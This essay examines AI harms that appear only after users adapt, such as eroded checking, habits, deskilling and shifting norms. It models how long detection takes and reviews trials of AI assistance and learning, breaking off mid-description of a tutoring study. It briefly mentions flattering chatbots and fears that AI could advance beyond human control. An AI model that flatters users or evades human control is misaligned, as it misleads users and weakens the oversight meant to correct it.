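# AI harms that appear only after people change: can the time needed to observe them be shortened?

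## The claim that some AI harms cannot be observed sooner

Some harms from artificial intelligence occur only after users or the people around them have changed in response to a system. They may have learned how far to trust it, formed habits around it, lost a skill they no longer practise, or come to regard something new as normal. Such harms are *adaptation-dependent*. An appealing claim is that the wait to see them depends on people, so faster progress in AI does not shorten it.

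In an invented example, an employee of an insurance company answers customers' questions with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant drafts a hundred answers a week, and two of them are wrong. In the first week, the employee checks every draft against the policy document and corrects both. But the drafts are nearly always right and checking them is dull, so by the third month he checks only one in ten. About 1.8 wrong answers a week now reach customers, although the assistant is as accurate as before. Some of these customers will learn only after a burst pipe that they have no cover. A test in week one, however thorough, would have found that the employee and the assistant together sent customers no wrong answers.

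Some late failures can be observed sooner. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) mentions the early Bing chatbot "Sydney", which went wrong in long conversations because its developers evidently had not expected anyone to continue past a handful of turns. A tester could have held a longer conversation in an afternoon, but the failure in the insurance office depends on three months of one person's experience.

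### Releasing in steps

The delay matters because AI companies look for failures through *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in steps, observing what goes wrong in use, and correcting the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It thought it could do little to practice for that with the systems of the day except handle them with extra caution, so it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks it can learn from each how to make the next one safe. An older OpenAI post, *Language model safety and misuse*, says the company learned more about misuse from two years of outside access to its models than it could have from research alone, partly because the misuse often took different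 forms from the ones it had feared most.

The method works well for misuse. A spammer who gets access on Monday can send spam the same day, and the company can act before it releases the next model. The method's safety value depends on finding each failure before the next release repeats or enlarges it. But suppose the insurer's supplier releases a new version every two months, and the decline in checking takes five months to discover. By then the supplier has released two more versions, perhaps with authority to approve claims as well as explain them, and the fourth version is the first that can benefit from the discovery.

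OpenAI does consider slow social change. Its list of failures includes shifts in dominant values and norms. OpenAI also says that one purpose of iterative deployment is to give society time to adapt, which its earlier *Our approach to AI safety* called crucial. This treats adaptation as a protection, and it often is one, since people learn what a chatbot tends to get wrong. But adaptation can also weaken protection, as it did when the employee stopped checking.

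### Four ways in which people change

*Trust calibration* is how a person's reliance on a system comes to match, or fails to match, its reliability. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to convert cooking measurements, find it right twenty times in a row, and then trust it on a child's dose of paracetamol. The harm is an error that the person would once have caught. People can also come to trust a tool too little, as when one embarrassing mistake puts a user off a tool that would have helped, though this harm leaves little evidence.

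A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation, and it forms by repetition. A student who opens a chatbot whenever she receives an essay question, before she has finished reading it, has a habit, even though she may trust the answers very little. The habit harms her when she keeps using the chatbot after it has stopped helping her. Someone who opens a companion chatbot every night in bed may lose sleep or no longer call friends.

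*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The standard everyday example is a driver who has followed spoken directions for years and cannot find the way home when the phone stops working. This harm stays hidden as long as the aid works, and it is worst when the person needs the lost skill to notice that the aid has failed. Deskilling differs from never acquiring the skill. A nineteen-year-old who has always driven with satnav has lost no skill, so comparing her abilities before and after she started using it would show no decline.

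*Norms*, finally, are shared expectations about what people do or ought to do. In an office where most people draft email with an AI assistant, they may come to expect replies within the hour, and a colleague who writes her own messages begins to look slow or rude. She is harmed although she has never used the system, so a study of its users would miss her.

### What the wait consists of

*Observation time* is the time from first exposure to an AI system until someone can recognise the harm. It has three parts. During the *onset delay*, the harm does not yet exist. During the growth period, it exists but is too small to distinguish from chance. During the *detection lag*, anyone who looked could measure it, but nobody has yet measured and reported it. Suppose the insurance employee checks every draft for six weeks and starts skipping some in the seventh. By the twelfth week, the wrong answers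 stand out from the usual complaints, and in the twentieth the company discovers them in an audit. The onset delay is six weeks, the growth period another six, and the detection lag eight.

Monthly audits would cut the last eight of those twenty weeks by at least half. Watching more people would shorten the middle stretch. If 500 employees each skip checking one draft in twenty in the seventh week, about 50 wrong answers go out that week, whereas a single employee would let one through every ten weeks. Neither measure shortens the first six weeks, because there are no wrong answers to find then.

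Epidemiologists have long made a similar distinction. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describe an induction period, from first exposure to the first steps of a disease, and a latent period, from those first steps until symptoms or a test for early signs reveal the disease. Onset delay corresponds roughly to induction, and the other two parts of observation time to latency. A better test shortens only latency. The match is loose because people may already be changing before any harm exists. In week five, the employee still opens every document, but he spends ten seconds on each instead of a minute. Early signs like this make a *substitute measure* conceivable, an early measurement from which researchers predict a later outcome.

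In 1981 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that a disease has a long or short induction period only in relation to a particular cause. By the same reasoning, there is no single waiting time for "AI harm", and an estimate for lost skill can't be applied to shifting norms. Rothman also warned that assuming the wrong length for the wait biases a study towards finding no effect. If analysts count people as exposed before the cause has had time to act, they mix unaffected people with affected ones and dilute the result. A survey would risk this error if it pooled people who started using AI last week with people who have used it for two years. Rothman proposed repeating the analysis with different assumed lengths, but this helps only if the data cover a long enough period to include the right one.

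Some harms go unnoticed even after they exist because the AI's help masks them. To detect them, researchers can use the *withdrawal test*, in which they take the AI away and measure how people perform or behave without it. In a careful version, they first measure everyone unaided, then have one group work with the AI while a comparable group works without it, and finally give both groups the same task without AI. If the groups started level and the first now does worse, the loss is in the people's own performance. Measurements taken with the AI switched on would have recorded only the joint performance of person and machine, which may well have improved in the meantime.

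The test has limitations. People may do badly on their first day without the assistant simply because they are readjusting to an old routine, so researchers need to measure again some days later to distinguish temporary difficulty from lost skill. The test works best for deskilling. It reveals little about norms unless a whole office stops using the tool at once, because one person's abstinence doesn't change what everyone else expects. Withdrawing the assistant after one week also shows only the effects of one week of use.

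### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the claim is that no method can make evidence of harms that appear only after people change available sooner. The weak version is only that faster model development does not by itself do so.

Part of the strong version is true by definition, since nobody can observe a harm that does not exist yet. But evidence that a harm is coming can appear before the harm does. If ten-second checks in week five reliably predicted wrong answers in week twelve, the employer would have evidence seven weeks early, and the strong version would be false for that harm. It would also be false if experimenters could speed up the adaptation itself, for instance by giving people three months' worth of drafts in three days. Whether this would work depends on whether trust changes with the number of answers a person has seen or the time over which they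 have seen them, which experiments could test.

The weak version still holds after either discovery. Releasing a model in March instead of September does not make an employee tire of checking any sooner after he starts to use it. The words "by itself" are needed because better AI might help indirectly, by searching usage logs for early signs or simulating users. In that case a research method would shorten the wait, and researchers would first have to build it and test it against people who did live through the months. The weak version is still enough to pose a problem for iterative deployment, because when releases are closer together, more of them happen during the same wait. Proposals to slow releases also need no stronger claim.

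### Where the idea comes from

The earliest similar argument is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about control, and his dilemma holds whatever the reason people cannot foresee the effects. In the claim about AI, the reason is that the effects do not exist until people have changed.

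In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated how far very capable AI could speed up biology. He guessed that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in five to ten years, but doubted that a century of progress would fit into one. Experiments and hardware design, he wrote, have a certain "latency", and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what logic alone cannot tell them. He added that massive parallelism might be possible on top of this. Parallelism helps a great deal in biology, where many discoveries do not depend on one another, but it helps less in studying how people adapt. Observing a thousand employees for one week yields a thousand weeks of data, but those data cover only the first week of adaptation.

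Amodei's essay also offers points for a reply. He expects intelligence to find ways around such limits in the long run. For drugs against ageing, a process that takes decades, he guesses that the most important need may be reliable biomarkers, which are substitute measures. He does count people's willingness to change their habits among the limiting factors, but as a limit on the benefits of AI.

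Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people need time to change their workflows and habits and to learn to avoid the risks, even though a new product can reach everyone online on the day of its release. Narayanan wrote in slides for the World Bank that "adoption happens at human speed". Their historical example is electrification. Productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign the whole factory. Narayanan gave a more recent example in a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. About a year after the first "reasoning" models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day.

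The follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports, however, that use of these models rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose automatically when to apply them. Exposure can evidently jump when a company changes a default. Users start adapting only then, so exposure can be rapid even when adaptation is slow, and a large population may be well into the onset delay before anyone has data on what happens at the end of it.

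Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slowness good news on the whole, since it gives institutions time to respond. They come closest to claiming that some harms cannot be observed sooner when they say there are hard limits to how fast AI can gain knowledge through experiments on people and organisations. But they attribute those limits to the social harm of experimenting, which is a different obstacle from the time people take to change. Their follow-up essay gives a reason to doubt that forecasts could replace waiting. AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote the essay.

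Neither Amodei nor Narayanan and Kapoor state the claim about harms in this form. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) come closer to it in *Long-term Measurements*. They define longitudinal effects as impacts that become more pronounced, or appear at all, only with continued use, including over-reliance, deskilling, emotional dependence and shifts in belief. They criticize safety tests for mostly examining a single moment. A user who mentions depressive thoughts in one session may cause little alarm, but the same remarks across many sessions can form a trend. Their definition is broader than the claim because it includes effects that are present from the start and only grow, which a short study with enough participants could find. The controlled trials they cite as examples lasted three to twelve weeks.

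Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss whether faster model development would shorten the wait, but they hope for methods that would count against the strong version of the claim. They want developers to detect harmful changes from the text of conversations while the changes are under way, which would cut the detection lag. They also list simulated users as one way to gather long-run data. Simulated users could shorten the onset delay as well, if they changed over simulated months as people do over real months.

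## The argument step by step, with a worked model

The weak version of the claim is that faster model development does not by itself make evidence of these harms available sooner. It rests on three premises:

1. The harm occurs only after people have changed.
2. That change takes time.
3. The time it takes does not depend on how fast companies build models.

If all three are true, building a model faster does not shorten the time from people's first use of it to the first evidence of harm. A company that finishes a model in March instead of September may still learn about its effects six months earlier, because people began using it six months earlier. But by then they will have used it for just as long, and any damage will be just as advanced.

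### Testing the premises

Adaptation-dependent harms, by definition, require people to change first. Which harms belong in that category is an empirical question, and discovering a harm late does not show that it belongs. Suppose researchers find that a year with a companion chatbot leaves people lonelier. The users may have gradually stopped calling their friends, which would make the harm adaptation-dependent. Or the chatbot may have made each of them slightly lonelier from the first evening, and earlier studies had too few participants to detect the effect. In that case, a larger study could have found the harm without waiting for anyone to change.

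People also differ in how quickly they change. The onset delay in the insurance office was six weeks because one employee checked every draft for that long. Among 10,000 employees, a few would start skipping checks on their second day, and the average number of wrong answers would rise slowly from then on. The onset delay for a population is therefore only as long as that of its quickest members, so it is long only when something delays everyone. For example, nobody loses a skill on the first day without practice, and colleagues can't come to expect replies within the hour until many of them have the assistant.

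The premise that change takes time is the least controversial, but depending on why it takes time, the wait may be easy to shorten. If the employee's trust depends on the number of drafts he has seen, his checking would decline in a quarter of the time in an office that handled four hundred drafts a week instead of a hundred. If a habit needs many separate days to form, more repetitions per day will not help. Some changes are also quick already. A user can give up on a chatbot within a minute of one embarrassing mistake, well before any company could release another model.

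The premise most open to doubt is that how fast people change does not depend on how fast AI is built. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that the two are linked, because faster development and deployment create friction that slows development again. Companies strain as they grow, chips that serve customers can't be used for research, and the public turns against a technology that is changing life too quickly. But this is an effect of people's reactions on the pace of building, and the premise denies only that the pace of building affects how fast people change. If Leicht is right, people still take as long to change, and fewer AI systems are released in that time.

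One of his historical examples does bear on the premise. Weaving was automated suddenly, which led to violent uprisings, whereas farming changed slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. If speed made the difference, it affected what harm occurred as well as when. Fast AI releases might then cause harms that slow ones would not, and a study of people who had adapted gradually would miss those harms.

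Frequent releases could also keep people from adapting. An employee who has learned where one version of the assistant goes wrong may have to start again with the next, and if a new version arrives every week, he may never finish learning. The premise would then be false, because faster building would have lengthened the time people take to change. But the conclusion would still hold, since it is only that faster building does not *shorten* the wait. Refuting it would require showing that faster building makes people change sooner or makes the change easier to detect.

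### What a faster build saves

Suppose a developer takes six months to build a model and six months to observe its effects on users, and does not start on the next model until it has finished observing. One cycle takes 12 months. If the developer learns to build ten times faster, the cycle falls to 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 months, which makes the whole process about 1.8 times as fast. Even if building were instant, the cycle would still take six months, half its original length.

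In general, if building takes B months and observing takes W, then building k times faster gives a cycle of B/k + W months, and the cycle can never become more than 1 + B/W times as fast. The same limit applies to any job in which only one part speeds up. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

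The shorter the build time already is, the less time faster building can save. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines how quickly AI could speed up its own development, puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Further training of an existing model takes much less. With three months of building and six of observing, the cycle takes nine months, and faster building could make it at most one and a half times as fast.

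Forethought treats such lags as a reason why progress is unlikely to become extremely sudden, although it thinks AI might shorten them. It considers the time needed to train models, make chips and build chip factories, but not the time users take to change. Waiting for users to change need not delay progress, because an AI system can help build its successor before anyone knows how it affects the public. The 12-month cycle therefore applies only if a developer chooses to wait. Otherwise, the developer can build as fast as its computers allow, though this causes problems elsewhere.

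### Releases made before the first evidence

For a developer who does not wait, the useful number is how many more models come out before anyone understands the effects of the first. It equals the observation time divided by the interval between releases. If observation takes 26 weeks, the number is about 3.7 when a new model appears every seven weeks and 26 when one appears every week.

The seven weeks are a rough guess at the present pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that models that topped its index of AI capabilities held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. That figure covers all companies, so it may be too short for someone who uses a single company's products. It may also be too long, because it leaves out every release that did not take the lead.

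If releases speed up from one every seven weeks to one a week, the observation time must also fall sevenfold, from 26 weeks to 26 days, to keep the number of releases per observation period at 3.7. Whether that is possible depends on what takes up the 26 weeks. More frequent audits would shorten a long detection lag but would not help with a skill that takes five months to fade.

Rapid releases also make it hard to tell what caused a harm. By week 26, an ordinary user has worked with four or five versions, and a decline in checking might be due to any of them or to their sequence. Researchers could isolate the original version's effect by keeping some people on it throughout, but by then hardly anyone else would be using it. The result would apply to later versions only to the extent that they resemble the original.

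### How far more participants can replace time

A company with millions of users might hope to find a slow harm early by studying a very large number of them. Standard statistics can show when this works. The numbers below are illustrative, and I have assumed values I can't know, such as the final size of the harm.

Suppose researchers assign people at random to use an AI assistant or to go without it. The harm to the users grows quickly at first and then levels off:

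E(t) = H(1 − e^(−t/T))

Here E(t) is the average harm after t days, H is its final size, and T is the time constant. The harm reaches 63% of H after T days, 86% after 2T days, and 95% after 3T days.

Two groups of people differ a little by chance even if the assistant does nothing. With n people in each group, researchers can expect to detect a difference once it exceeds about

2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

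where SD, the standard deviation, measures how much individuals vary. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of catching a real difference of that size.

Suppose the final harm is 0.2 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the time constant is 90 days. With 500 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.177 SD, or 89% of the final harm. Users reach that level after about 195 days. With 50,000 in each group, the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.018 SD, which users reach after about eight days.

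The right-hand column of the table adds an onset delay of six weeks, during which the harm is zero for everyone.

| People in each group | Days to detection, no onset delay | Days to detection, six-week onset delay |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 414 | 456 |
| 500 | 195 | 237 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 131 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 72 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 45 |

With 392 people or fewer in each group, the harm never becomes large enough to detect reliably, however long the researchers wait. A small study that runs for two years and finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. At the other end of the table, more people bring less and less. Going from 5,000 to 500,000 in each group saves 27 days, and the six weeks of onset delay remain. If D is the onset delay, the time to detection is

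D − T × ln(1 − 2.8 × SD × √(2/n) / H)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but D, the onset delay that everyone shares, stays the same. No sample size can therefore reduce the time needed to observe the harm below D.

Detecting a harm early also leaves researchers unsure how large it will become. In the first days the curve is almost a straight line with slope H/T, so researchers can estimate the ratio of the final harm to the time constant but learn very little about either one separately. For example, a harm four times as large and four times as slow as the one above has H = 0.8 SD and T = 360 days. After eight days both harms have reached about 0.017 SD. After 90 days the smaller harm is at 0.13 SD and the larger at 0.18 SD, and after a year they are at 0.20 and 0.51 SD. By then the smaller harm has nearly reached its full size, while the larger one still has more than a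 third of its growth ahead.

Even with 50,000 people in each group, researchers who knew that one of these two curves was correct would need about seven weeks to tell reliably which one. In practice, they would have to consider many other curves too. A company might therefore know in the second week that its assistant does some harm, but have to decide about the next release without knowing whether the harm will stay minor.

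All this depends on several assumptions. One is that people are assigned to the groups at random. If they choose for themselves whether to use the assistant, the groups may differ from the start, and a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of that difference. Another is that the groups stay separate. A company can keep its assistant from 50,000 people, but it can't stop them from using a competitor's.

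To study norms, researchers would have to assign whole offices. Suppose each office has 50 people who resemble one another moderately, with a correlation of 0.1. Then 50,000 people provide only as much information as about 8,500 independent ones, and detection takes 22 days instead of eight.

The measure must also be valid. An employer who counts complaints will find no harm among customers who don't yet know they have no cover, however many there are. The researchers must also test only once, on a day fixed in advance. If they check every morning and stop at the first striking difference, their false alarm rate will be far above 5%.

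The assumption most likely to fail in a short study is that there is no *novelty effect*, a response to something new that fades or reverses as people get used to it. Suppose the assistant also makes people more careful at first, which improves their work by 0.1 SD, and this benefit fades with a time constant of 14 days. On day eight the benefit is still 0.056 SD, while the harm is only 0.017 SD. With 50,000 people in each group, researchers would conclude with high statistical confidence that the assistant helps, and a larger sample would make them more confident in this mistake. The harm exceeds the benefit only after about day 16.

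### Objections to the wait

Researchers could try to avoid the wait by studying the heaviest users, but the results may be biased because people choose how much they use a chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a day accumulates as many hours in three months as a half-hour-a-day user does in two years. Some heavy users may have been lonely to begin with, so comparing them with light users would make the chatbot appear to cause loneliness that was already there. The comparison could also understate harm, because people whom the chatbot upsets may stop using it, leaving those who tolerate it best.

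Researchers could remove this bias by randomly assigning people to heavy or light use, but they still would not know whether three months of heavy use has the same effect as two years of light use. If the harm comes from a bedtime habit, it may depend on the number of bedtimes, however long each conversation lasts. There are about 90 bedtimes in three months and 730 in two years. Heavy users can provide a warning, but only a long enough study can show whether it was right.

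A more serious objection is that people may adapt to chatbots in general, not to each version separately. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some people have had almost four years to adapt. If they are adapting to the general experience of asking a machine and receiving a fluent answer, we can learn a good deal about a model released last week by studying people who started in 2023. In that case, the wait does not start over with each of the 3.7 releases.

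This objection implies that researchers can observe the harm sooner, but also that users are exposed to it sooner, because they bring their habits to each new version. Suppose the insurance employee, who now checks one draft in ten, receives a new version that gets four answers in a hundred wrong instead of two. About 3.6 wrong answers reach customers in its first week. The harm has no onset delay because the employee had already stopped checking most drafts. A trial with newcomers, who check everything, would find no harm in that week, so developers should also test new versions on people who have used the old ones for a long time.

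Evidence about one version applies to another only to the extent that they are alike in the relevant respect. Researchers may learn little about an assistant that approves claims from years of experience with one that drafts answers. Rothman's point that the wait for a disease depends on the particular cause applies here too. And where nearly everyone already uses chatbots, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group of people who have not adapted to them.

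Better AI may also change how fast people adapt, which is the most direct challenge to the premise of independence. It could slow useful adaptation and speed up the harmful kind. Suppose the insurance employee needs to see ten wrong drafts to learn what kinds of question the assistant gets wrong. At two a week, this takes him five weeks. With a model that makes a tenth as many errors, it takes fifty. He also has more reason to stop checking the drafts, and may do so in one month instead of three.

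Faster development brings such models sooner, so it could shorten the onset delay, but it would do so by making the harm arrive sooner. If the harm and the evidence of it both come two months early, nobody gains time to prevent the harm. The evidence may even become harder to get, because fewer of the unchecked drafts are wrong. If the final harm falls to a tenth of its former size while people vary as much as before, a study needs a hundred times as many participants to detect it.

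Finally, a more capable analyst may need fewer observations. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but says this limit is "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". A good enough thinker can find the answer in existing data, devise a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build equipment that speeds up the experiments. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping was done in the last two years with improved methods.

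These possibilities differ in how well they apply to people who are adapting. AI companies hold years of conversations that a capable analyst could search for early signs. A quicker test would be a substitute measure, and running many tests at once would amount to using a larger sample, which is still subject to the floor described above. The genome project is a poor parallel because the genome already existed and the equipment caused the delay, whereas in the insurance office, what researchers want to measure has not happened yet.

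The supplement's other historical example is closer. The eclipse observations of 1919 came years after Einstein's general theory of relativity, but careful physicists already had reason to believe the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. An equally good theory of how people come to trust machines would let researchers calculate the result of a six-month study in advance, but no such theory exists. One could reply that nobody can rule it out, because AI might devote much more thought to the problem than people ever have. That is a fair reply to the strong version of the claim, but it doesn't help someone who must decide about a release this year.

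The supplement also suggests building things that work whichever way an uncertain question turns out, which would make some observations unnecessary. For example, the insurer could include one deliberately wrong draft in every fifty, catch it before it reaches a customer, and tell any employee who missed it. This takes a little time and would be worth doing even if employees kept checking carefully, so the insurer doesn't need to know in advance whether they will stop. But the insurer has to think of the harm first, and observing people is partly a way to find harms that nobody thought of.

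### What follows for the pace of releases

One could infer that companies should release models less often. If observation takes 26 weeks and releases come 26 weeks apart, developers can have evidence about each model before they release the next. But improvements, including those in safety, would also reach people later, and waiting produces evidence only if someone uses the time to measure.

A related argument about the economy is that a second model three months after the first may add more disruption than benefit, because firms, contracts and careers take years to adjust to a new technology. But firms don't have to adapt to each model in turn. A company that adopts AI in 2026 can skip the models of 2023, much as some countries went straight to mobile phones. The argument also concerns how much change people can absorb rather than how soon anyone can observe its effects.

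The prominent calls of 2026 for slower AI development give other reasons. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to the full text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), they want to buy time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. A slow change in users might count as an emerging risk, but the signatories are mainly concerned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond human control.

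Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants time for risk prevention to keep up with capabilities. He hopes an extra year or two would let researchers advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and he welcomes more time for public deliberation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to test and evaluate models. A slowdown would also leave time to observe how six months of using a model affects a person, which is different from testing the model.

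OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to giving a reason based on people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development may have to slow to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities. He too treats adaptation as a protection. Someone worried about harms that depend on adaptation would want to know what else happens to people during that time.

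A company could also keep releasing models at the same pace and follow users for longer. It could choose 1% of its users at random, leave them on an old version for a year, and compare them with the rest. It could also regularly ask a sample of long-standing users to do a task unaided. Mitchell and colleagues call for long-term measurement, which fits this approach. The company would still release three or four more models before the first results came in, so the approach is reasonable only if the company can undo the harm afterwards. An insurer that can reintroduce checks in a week would find it harder to restore the judgement of employees who have not read a policy document for two years, and by then it may have nobody left who could teach them.

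Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the slow spread of technology and on resilience, meaning defences distributed across society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* presents slow spread as the reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, and resilience as the answer to misuse. Both arguments can be extended to people who change slowly through ordinary use, though neither was made about them. For example, random checks in an insurance office are a form of resilience that works whichever model the office uses.

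Slow spread would limit how many people a harm reaches before anyone discovers it. If a product gains its users evenly over ten years, only 5% of them have started by week 26, and the other 95% can benefit from what researchers learned from the first 5%. But Narayanan also advises policymakers to "promote diffusion", and the more they succeed, the smaller this protection becomes. It disappears when a company changes a default for all its users at once, because all of them have already been exposed by week 26.

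## Controlled experiments with AI assistants, from ten minutes to several weeks

The insurance employee and the curves for how harm grows are invented, but researchers have also run experiments on real people. They randomly assigned people to use an AI system or not, or to use different versions of one, for periods ranging from about ten minutes to several weeks. In some of the short experiments, people did worse on their own after using an assistant for a few minutes, which seems to contradict the idea that such harm takes months to appear.

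### Ten minutes of fractions

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid Americans to solve fraction problems online. In the first of three experiments, one group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and the group did three more problems alone. The control group did all fifteen without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

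The second experiment repeated the first with a short unaided pretest and eleven assisted problems. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the assistant and three without. The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment, which everyone did without the assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
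|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems and skipped more in every experiment. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

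The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the assistant. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weak members. In the second experiment everyone took the pretest unaided, which avoided this bias, and the difference between the groups in problems solved fell from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. The reading experiment found a difference of 0.42 SD, but it had so few people that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.73.

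Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's results.

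Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be causal, because people chose for themselves what to ask for, so hints could still do harm. For example, people who had access to the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had help from AI. They may have been better at fractions or more willing to work. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems may have been too few to reveal such a difference.

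Several things could explain why the AI group did worse. The control group had just worked through eleven or twelve problems, while people who copied the AI's answers had hardly practised. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to go that quickly, so working alone feels harder than before. People may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. The second experiment tried to allow for this by also giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it. But that sidebar contained only solutions to the pretest, which people had already seen, so they probably missed it less than the AI group missed the assistant.

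An experiment with logic puzzles gives some support to the explanation based on practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes three phases of play, with AI help available only in the second. The researchers randomly varied the price of help, and people asked for more of it when it was cheap. Between the first phase and the last, the average reward rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 among those for whom help was expensive, and 1.32 among those for whom it was cheap. One would expect this order if each request replaced some practice. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between no help and cheap help passed only a lenient test (one-sided p < 0.10).

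### Learning something new

In 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which software engineers learned Trio, a programming library new to all of them, with or without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. After two coding tasks they took a quiz, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers need to notice faulty code written by an assistant. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance.

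Liu and colleagues cite this trial as evidence of deskilling, but the engineers had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The trial measured a failure to learn, and it has no bearing on whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have. Researchers can also observe a failure to learn without a long wait, because an engineer who lets the assistant write the code has missed the practice by the end of the task. The engineer need not have changed in any other way, so this harm is not adaptation-dependent.

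The engineers who delegated the most to the assistant had the lowest scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment allows a causal estimate of AI's average effect, while the comparison between ways of using AI is only descriptive. That comparison also includes few people, since only about half of the 52 engineers had AI.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some students could use any AI tool, and about 70% of these did. All of them then took a test without help, and another a week later. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the control group averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher on the second,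 where it averaged 50.0%. The benefit shrank from 0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations. Students who had been given access to AI also wrote better essays without help in the second session, by 0.24 SD.

One reason for the opposite result may be that both groups had the same amount of time and something useful to do with it. Students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching, whereas people in the fraction experiments who saved time by copying an answer moved on to the next problem. The students also mostly asked the AI to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classify 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both.

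The students who had the AI do the work handed in better essays on the first day, but a week later, without AI, that advantage was gone. This fits the pattern among the engineers, but the students, like the engineers, had chosen how to use the AI. If about half of the 211 students had access to it, the 9% is about seven people.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews these trials and describes another, by Fan and colleagues, with 117 participants. ChatGPT improved participants' essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned. The immediate effect of AI on learning can evidently be harmful, beneficial or close to zero, depending on the task and perhaps on what people ask the AI to do.

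Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this last possibility properly by randomising the kind of help students received. The experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, took place in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost reports that it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four ninety-minute sessions. Some students practised with "GPT Base", an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others practised with "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The control group had no AI.

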